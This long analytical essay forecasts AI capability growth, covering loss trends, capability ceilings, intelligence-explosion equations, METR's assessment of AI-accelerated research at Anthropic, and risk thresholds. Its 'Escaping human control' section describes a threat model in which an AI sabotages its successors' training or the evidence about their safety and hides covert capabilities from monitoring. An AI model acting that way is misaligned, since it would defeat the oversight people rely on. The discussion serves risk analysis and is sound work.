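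The test data may also have exaggerated the change. OpenAI used a small sample, and Ord worries that its newer models did better on that sample partly because their training included more code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested the role of code with 19 models whose weights anyone can download. It measured their loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and the three losses correlated strongly. This makes code a less likely explanation for the fall, but Ivanov could not test OpenAI's own models or its private code.

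A smaller concern is that GPT-4o's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produces longer tokens than GPT-4's, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the early progress was faster than it looks and the acceleration was smaller. But this couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

Anthropic's data provide a partial check, since the two companies used different test data and only the shapes of their curves can be compared. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. An internal model reached 0.225 in November, a fall of about 0.04 a year since April. This recent rate is somewhat inflated because the April model had been announced, while the November model is still unreleased.

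Anthropic's loss thus fell about twice as fast as before, while OpenAI's fell seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A backlog most likely explains much of the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss, and pretraining probably also improved somewhat faster across the industry.

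### Flat loss and rising capability

Capability kept rising while OpenAI's loss was flat, because loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
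| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

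The reverse puzzle arose in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no break. METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a hypothesis to explain this in an unfinished research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason step by step before answering, and progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores when the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from longer reasoning and its recent ones more from better base models, overall capability could have risen smoothly. Ge and colleagues proposed a similar split between base abilities and reasoning, but they also forecast that both would flatten, which the METR note does not.

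Ivanov's data give a rough estimate of how much a real pretraining wall would slow progress. He used the 19 models to predict the capability score from the loss and the release date. At a constant loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Progress without better pretraining was therefore 52% as fast, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. In the worked example, a wall today would lengthen the doubling time from four months to just under eight, with a range of five to eleven. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models, especially if developers had no other way left to improve them. His models also cover only 18 months, so they can't show how long reinforcement learning alone could sustain progress.

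### From inputs to a range of ceilings

The equation for effective compute also converts limits on the inputs into a ceiling. If compute can still grow by a factor F and efficiency by a factor G, capability levels off at (FG)^a times its present level. With a at 0.75, the worked example gives:

| Growth left in compute (F) | Growth left in efficiency (G) | Ceiling (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 10× | 32 |
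| 100× | 10× | 178 |
| 100× | 100× | 1,000 |
| 100× | 10,000× | 32,000 |

A hundredfold increase in compute is a reasonable central guess. Nine hundred times GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly two hundred times the 10²⁶ that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below. The actual increase could be smaller, because some developers already use more compute than Anthropic does, and training runs that large would depend on the new sites being built and paid for.

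With that much growth left in compute, the ceiling falls below 100 only if efficiency improves less than 4.6-fold from now on. At the assumed pace, it would improve that much in 13 months. Someone who expects such a low ceiling has to explain why better data and algorithms would almost stop helping within about a year, or why developers won't get the extra compute. Until 2026, the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss looked like evidence that data and algorithms would stall in this way, but it no longer does.

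The high ceilings are uncertain because they assume that each further increase in effective compute will help as much as earlier ones did. If the exponent a fell from 0.75 to 0.5, hundredfold growth in both inputs would lead to a ceiling of 100 instead of 1,000. To detect such a fall, a forecaster would have to check whether each tenfold increase in effective compute still improves performance on real tasks as much as the last one did, because physical limits on chips or power would not reveal it.

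## Allow for AI speeding up its own development

The dates in the worked example assume that the growth rate, k, stays constant until a ceiling lowers it. But AI models now help build their successors. If better models speed up that work, k rises with capability, and growth is faster than exponential until something stops it. Growth can still plateau in this case, but it does so sooner and after a steeper rise.

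The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Growth accelerates only if the extra help from each improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of the next one.

### When feedback beats diminishing returns

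Economists usually model such feedback by raising capability to a power r:

dA/dt = kA^r

Ord goes through the possible values. At r = 0, capability grows in a straight line. Between 0 and 1 it grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential (r = ½ gives a quadratic curve). At r = 1 the equation is the ordinary exponential. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date on which the equation gives infinite capability. If capability starts at 1, the solution for any r other than 1 is

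A(t) = (1 − (r − 1)kt)^(−1/(r − 1))

and when r is above 1, the asymptote comes at t = 1/((r − 1)k).

The value of r depends on how research works. Many recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by 74% instead of 100%. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find once people have found the easy ones. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because the population grew too.

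AI changes the equation because better AI also supplies more research labour. Let A now stand for AI's computational efficiency and C for the compute that a company devotes to research. If AI does all the research, labour is L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β), so r = 1 + λ − β

With constant compute, growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β.

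Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, so that r is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the labour doubles too, which raises research output 1.74-fold. New ideas also become harder to find, which cuts the growth rate by about a third, so the growth rate ends up 15% higher. Swapping the two exponents makes r 0.8, and the growth rate then falls by 13% with every doubling. The feedback is still powerful here, since r would be only 0.2 without it. AI can therefore make research much faster than it would otherwise be while growth continues to slow.

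If capability in the worked example follows the same equation, with the same growth rate at the start, it reaches these levels after:

| Exponent (r) | Level 100 | Level 1,000 | Level 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44 months | 86 months | 36 years |
| 1 | 27 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1.2 | 17 months | 22 months | 27 months |

With r at 1.2, the equation gives infinite capability after 29 months. Multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − A/K), as in the logistic equation, adds a ceiling of K. With K at 1,000, capability reaches 100 after less than 18 months and 900 after about 25, and the curve is nearly flat before an exponential without a ceiling reaches 100.

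### Why the length of each round matters

In the equation with r, all faster-than-exponential growth leads to a vertical asymptote, but Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. If the speed of growth is proportional to A log A instead, capability eventually exceeds any exponential but is finite on every date. He gives a plausible example in which A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes a little more productive as A grows, in proportion to log A. Rising growth rates therefore don't prove that an asymptote is approaching. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite.

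A second result matters more in practice because real improvement comes in rounds, with developers using each system to build a better one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite no matter how large the steps are. An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

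In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which computing speed doubles in two years and the researchers are themselves programs. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. In reality, only some rounds of improvement can be very short. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better pretraining process takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord expects the fast improvements to run out if there is no progress on the slow ones.

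Suppose that each round in the worked example doubles capability, that the first takes four months, and that each later round is 20% shorter than the last. With no minimum round length, capability becomes infinite after 20 months. If no round can be shorter than a month, capability reaches about 2,000 times its starting level by then and keeps doubling every month. If every round took four months, capability would reach 32 times its starting level in the same 20 months.

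Ord therefore considers the following course plausible:

1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much quicker.
4. Capability nears its ceiling and flattens.

This course also ends in an S-curve, as sceptics say growth will, but most of the rise comes in the second and third phases. Research could also become dangerously fast without the curve changing shape. If AI merely made everything happen ten times as fast, a decade of progress at the human pace would take one year.

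Early data provide little evidence about which course AI is on. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on the whole relation between capability and its speed of growth, including the part not yet observed. Near the borderline, small differences in the exponents change the outcome completely, and measurements of capability are rough. Ord would treat an exponent above 1 over some stretch as limited evidence for an explosion, and would also track how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

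### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on how much AI already speeds up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

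METR estimated a doubled pace for well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR added models from other developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

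The data include models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

The claim that AI caused the acceleration is harder to check than the acceleration itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible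 interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR used figures from that version to calculate 1.97 for one of the company's indicators. Because the two relied on shared data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July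 models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The acceleration is reasonably well supported, at least on tasks with clear answers. The 80% figure is an informed guess by people who saw more than they could publish.

### From a doubled pace to a forecast for 2027

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must have made researchers much more than twice as fast if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra wrote it in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted parts.

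Researchers improve algorithms, but capability also depends on training compute, which did not start growing faster. Suppose again that compute and efficiency each quadruple every year. To double the pace of progress without compute growing any faster, efficiency would have to grow 64-fold a year instead of fourfold, which is three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling that speed with labour alone takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

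Speeding up researchers tenfold achieves more than hiring ten times as many, because people get in each other's way. Cotra compares the speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to her estimate. But the match is weak evidence for either figure, because she relies on a chain of rough assumptions and the staff are reporting an impression. Cotra writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

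The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, also changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). This speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. They forecast when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before the report, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

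They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
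| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is skill in choosing which experiments to run. The first four methods are simple extrapolations, and only the last models further acceleration from automation.

The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. The February date deserves the least weight. In forecasts made less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. A miss that large may mean the model's structure is wrong, and selecting the few runs that happened to match doesn't correct it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and came to no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a more modest speed-up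 of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

### How strong the loop is

Full automation of AI research could arrive in 2027 without an intelligence explosion following it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these as separate questions. An explosion requires the feedback loop of AI improving AI to be strong enough that progress accelerates even with fixed compute, and he examines the loop's three stages.

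In the first stage, more capable models supply more research labour. This labour seems to have grown a great deal while capability rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress, so Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he previously thought. In the derivation of r, labour doubles when efficiency doubles. If labour grows faster, r is higher. For example, if labour grows in proportion to A^1.5, the exponent becomes 1 + 1.5λ − β. In the slowing case above, where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, this would raise the exponent from 0.8 to 1.1.

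More labour must then produce more total research effort, even though experiments also need compute. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. This evidence doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, so Davidson revised his opinion of this stage only slightly. METR reported no obvious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz also notes.

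Finally, more effort has to produce better models. Davidson became a little more optimistic about the returns to effort, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from progress getting easier. He considers the evidence as a whole a moderate update towards an intelligence explosion, but says that one may or may not happen. This seems a better reading than Cotra's naive extrapolation, which assumes that the acceleration will compound, because a doubled pace is compatible with an r above or below 1.

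### A late gain from reinforcement learning

The forum user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers an explanation of the doubling that doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own development. The leading scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace hardly changed until late 2025, when it doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving about a year later.

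This fits the timing well, and METR thinks that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025. It would also explain the drop to 1.4 when METR included other developers. The remaining objection is METR's judgment that AI is the main reason the fast pace has continued. Outsiders can't assess that judgment because Anthropic redacted the reasons.

The two explanations imply different rates of progress over the coming year. If the speedup is a late gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic would keep progressing at about twice its old pace, or more slowly once the gain runs out. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the pace would rise to three or four times the old one. Both explanations could be partly true, and a forecaster should give real weight to each until the year's progress can be seen.

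### Compute for experiments and harder ideas

An objection from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concerns the compute that researchers use to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

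If labour and compute both double, progress becomes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 1.46 times as fast, which is 46% of the acceleration. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is counted.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because a company can expand its experiments without making its training runs grow faster. The objection also matters for Cotra's tenfold estimate. In her simple model, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour if experiment compute stays the same, but only three times the labour if that compute triples too. A loop that needs more chips each round can still accelerate, but only as fast as companies can buy chips or divert them from other uses, so its rounds can't shorten as quickly as they could if it needed only better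 software.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His reasons include that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, that ideas get harder to find, and that better AI may be needed merely to prevent a slowdown. He expects extremely fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden leap to superintelligence, and he admits that he could be wrong. Naam wrote in September, before METR's assessment, and his argument that there was no sign of runaway acceleration is now weaker. His argument that ideas get harder to find is still sound, because it concerns β, and a single year of faster progress is weak evidence about β.

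Researchers can also measure AI's help directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The group with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times over the older model. The pilot used a single task where success is measured by the script's running time, so it is close to the best case for AI.

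The pilot measured how much AI helped with a problem that people had already chosen and defined. Assistants that are good only at such problems could still double a company's pace if its researchers supply the ideas. But the derivation of r assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people have to choose the direction, their time limits how short a round can get, however quickly the AI writes and runs the code. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Those figures would show whether the rounds are getting shorter, which a capability index can't show on its own.

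## Compare the ceiling with the thresholds that matter

When AI speeds up its own development, capability reaches every level below the ceiling sooner but never passes the ceiling. A ceiling (K) below the threshold (T) for a given effect therefore prevents that effect however fast progress is, while a ceiling above the threshold only delays it.

### How long a ceiling delays a threshold

An exponential reaches the threshold after ln(T/A₀)/k. To find the time for a logistic curve, set A(t) equal to T in its equation and solve for t:

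t = (1/k) × ln(T(K − A₀) / (A₀(K − T)))

Subtracting the exponential's time leaves a delay of ln((K − A₀)/(K − T))/k. If today's level (A₀) is far below the ceiling, K − A₀ is almost equal to K. Dividing by the doubling time, ln 2/k, then gives the delay in doublings:

delay ≈ log₂(1 / (1 − T/K))

Only the ratio T/K matters. A threshold at half the ceiling arrives one doubling late, a threshold at three quarters of it two doublings late, and a threshold at seven eighths three doublings late. In the worked example, where capability starts at 1, doubles every four months and has a large effect at 100, the exact figures are:

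| Ceiling (K) | Threshold as a share of the ceiling | Delay | Capability reaches 100 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | – | None | 26.6 months |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.6 months | 27.2 months |
| 200 | 50% | 4.0 months | 30.5 months |
| 125 | 80% | 9.2 months | 35.8 months |
| 110 | 91% | 13.8 months | 40.4 months |
| 101 | 99% | 26.6 months | 53.2 months |
| 90 | Above the ceiling | – | Never |

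A ceiling below the threshold of 100 prevents the effect, and one between 100 and 114 delays it by more than a year. Any higher ceiling delays it by less than a year. Suppose a forecaster thinks the ceiling could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000, with every order of magnitude equally likely. There is then a 25% chance that the effect never comes, a 74% chance that it comes less than a year late, and a chance of between one and two percent that it comes later than that. For most purposes, then, the forecaster only needs to estimate whether the ceiling is above or below the threshold.

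Feedback from AI research shortens the delay further. With the exponent r at 1.2 and a ceiling of 110, capability reaches 100 after about 23.5 months, three months earlier than it would on an ordinary exponential with no ceiling.

The range of ceilings that could still prevent the effect also shrinks as capability rises. Today it runs from 1 to 100. If growth continues, capability will reach 50 in less than two years, and then only a ceiling between 50 and 100 could prevent the effect. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that people who say AI will never reach some frightening level have to explain why, with a model of data centres and algorithms if they claim to understand the process. That seems fair, but people who expect the effect have to justify their threshold too. If the effect needs a capability of 10,000 instead of 100, a ceiling of 1,000 prevents it.

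### Automating AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, defines several thresholds unusually precisely. Its threshold for automated research covers any field where fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, which probably suits AI's current strengths and is easier to assess.

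Anthropic counts this threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. In the second, AI progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace that developers sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the speedup. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, effective compute that used to grow ninefold a year would have to grow 81-fold, and capability would double every two months instead of every four.

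In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as far from able to substitute for AI researchers. METR (2026) tested the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data on its own use of AI and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Such an extrapolation assumes that there is no ceiling between current capabilities and full automation.

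A doubled pace is much closer, and Anthropic may already have reached it. When the company released Opus 5.5, its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. Seven weeks later it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of that filing and points out that Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed it.

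When a company treats a threshold as met because it expects to reach it, the company is partly forecasting that no plateau is near. If progress flattened this winter, the models Anthropic expects would not arrive, and its decision would look premature. Waiting for proof also carries a risk, because acceleration shows up in a benchmark trend only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

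This threshold also affects when the others are reached. In its policy, Anthropic reasons that automated AI research could by itself make all the other threats develop very quickly. A ceiling just below full automation would therefore delay the other threats, but a ceiling above it might not last, because automated researchers could look for ways to raise it.

### Automating remote work

Lifland and colleagues use a demanding standard for office work called Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Such an AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. A less capable system could automate most remote work. To replace an ordinary bookkeeper, an employer only needs a system that does the job about as well for less money.

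How far away this is depends heavily on the measure. In METR's November update, the best models have a 50% time horizon of about a working week, but Naam's figures for 80% success on real work are in minutes. Benchmark tasks also come with instructions, while a remote employee spends part of the week finding out what colleagues want and still remembers it the next month.

The evidence about the ceiling is firmer. People already do all this work, so the threshold can't lie above human level. A plateau would protect these jobs only if it were below human level in at least one skill they require. Arguments that superintelligence is impossible don't bear on this, because these jobs don't require superintelligence.

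### Enabling mass-casualty weapons

Anthropic's policy separates two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model at the higher level, CB-2, can replace rare experts in developing a new weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists if it had only the AI models of 2023. With a CB-2 model, the team would not need the specialist.

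Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places that model above the lower level and, with some uncertainty, below the higher one. A future plateau would not bring capability back below the lower level. Protection now depends on safeguards, such as the filters on the version that Anthropic offers to the general public, and people do test them. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. The case is evidence of demand for such help, but it provides little evidence of how much difference the model would have made.

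For new weapons, the height of the ceiling still matters. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1 and was as good or slightly better at AI research, but Anthropic found it only modestly different in biology. It did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher level. Two models released within a month can't establish a plateau, but they show that progress towards one threshold need not bring another closer at the same speed.

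### Escaping human control

Anthropic's threshold for loss of control depends on how AI systems are used as well as what they can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. In the near term, Anthropic thinks the threshold is most likely to apply inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

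Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses this danger through a chain of claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation Anthropic lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes or could change suddenly with scale. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

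Anthropic's policy allows a developer's safety case to rely heavily on what the models can't do while the risk is merely plausible. Once the risk is harder to rule out, the developer also needs measures such as monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive. If capability soon levelled off at a low ceiling, a case based mainly on what the models can't do would stay valid for longer.

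But access and reliance can keep growing after capability has stopped, since they depend on what people decide to hand over to AI systems. As they grow, a system needs less capability to do serious damage, so a plateau below the threshold is reliable protection only if the threshold stays where it is. Suppose that in the worked example the ceiling is 90 and the threshold starts at 100 but drops by 5% a year. Capability then crosses the threshold after about 41 months, although the table gives "never" for a ceiling of 90.

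### How far above human level a plateau could lie

All four thresholds lie at or near the level of human experts, so a ceiling far above that level wouldn't stop AI from reaching any of them. Good expected machines to go much further and concluded, in the passage Ord quotes, that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". He didn't say how far, and his argument assumes that intelligence above the human level is possible and that machines can reach it.

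The philosopher David Chalmers examined both assumptions in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He accepted that the laws of physics and the limits of computation may cap intelligence, but saw little reason to think that people are close to the cap. Evolution did not select for the greatest possible intelligence, and the human skull had to fit through the birth canal. Chalmers also distinguished AI somewhat above human level from superintelligence, which he described as at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He treated diminishing returns as a separate obstacle. Each gain in intelligence might bring a smaller gain in the ability to design the next system, so progress could stall well below the cap.

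Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that physics would allow a brain that works a million times as fast as ours, because the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Such a brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he added an argument from evolution. A human brain is between three and four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar design, yet people build cities and spacecraft. He argued that if returns to better brains were falling steeply at our level, the difference between what humans and chimpanzees can do should be much smaller.

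The argument from speed is more convincing because it requires no new kind of intelligence. A machine that thinks exactly like a competent engineer, but a thousand times faster, would be far beyond human level for many purposes. The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to interpret, since much of what people can do comes from language and from knowledge inherited from earlier generations. Given both arguments, physics probably doesn't put the ceiling at human level, but neither argument is a reason to think that today's training methods will get much beyond it.

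Resources set an outer limit on growth. Ord notes that our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and that growth beyond it would be slow and cubic. A civilisation that expands at a constant speed fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth. An AI that needed a galaxy's energy to reach the highest intelligence would therefore spend a very long time at the level that one star allows.

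### Why progress could stop sooner

Ord argues that an intelligence explosion might level off well below the limits of intelligence. People who discuss such explosions sometimes assume that they end only at those limits, and so picture the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. But even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, and a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however clever its designer is. Such a reasoner could also lose a game that was stacked against it.

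Prediction has limits of its own. In a chaotic system such as the weather, where an error doubles every d days, a forecast that starts with an error of e stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E, which takes

d × log₂(E/e) days

If errors double every two days, measurements that are a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only 20 days. Exponential progress in the inputs therefore produces linear progress in the result. Ord expects similar difficulty in predicting any outcome that depends on other agents, because they may change their plans once they learn of a prediction.

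These limits apply to people as well. Human researchers also have to wait for trials to finish, and human forecasters have to predict the same weather. The limits restrict how far AI can surpass experts and how fast it can work once it has replaced them, but they are poor reasons to expect that it can't replace them.

Lack of feedback, unlike chaos, could put the ceiling below human level. Ord suggests that performance may plateau on tasks where a computer can't check the answer, and that even unlimited compute might not make present systems excel at them. Training data also lack much of what people know but seldom write down, such as why a company abandoned a project or how a good experiment feels when it starts to go wrong. This is a limit of current training methods, though. People learn judgment from a few slow and ambiguous outcomes, so some way of learning it exists.

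### Uneven plateaus

One skill could level off while others keep improving, and a general capability score would not show it. When METR's chart was new, *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* pointed out that models failed at some tasks that take people less than ten minutes but excelled at others that take hours or days. It also said models might improve more slowly at the tasks where they were weak. The particular gaps have since changed. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. On an open-ended research task, it still made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first.

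A lagging skill limits what the others can achieve. Kwa, who works at METR, argues in a LessWrong post that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. One commenter replies that output can at most double if coding originally took half the time. Another says that in practice, faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

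More generally, let s be the share of the original working time that AI can't speed up, and suppose AI does everything else f times as fast. The work as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/f)

However large f becomes, the overall speedup stays below 1/s. If people still have to do half the work, AI can at most double the pace. If they have to do a tenth of it, the limit is a tenfold speedup, and if a hundredth, a hundredfold. A plateau in one skill therefore leads to a plateau in output, even while coding benchmark scores keep rising.

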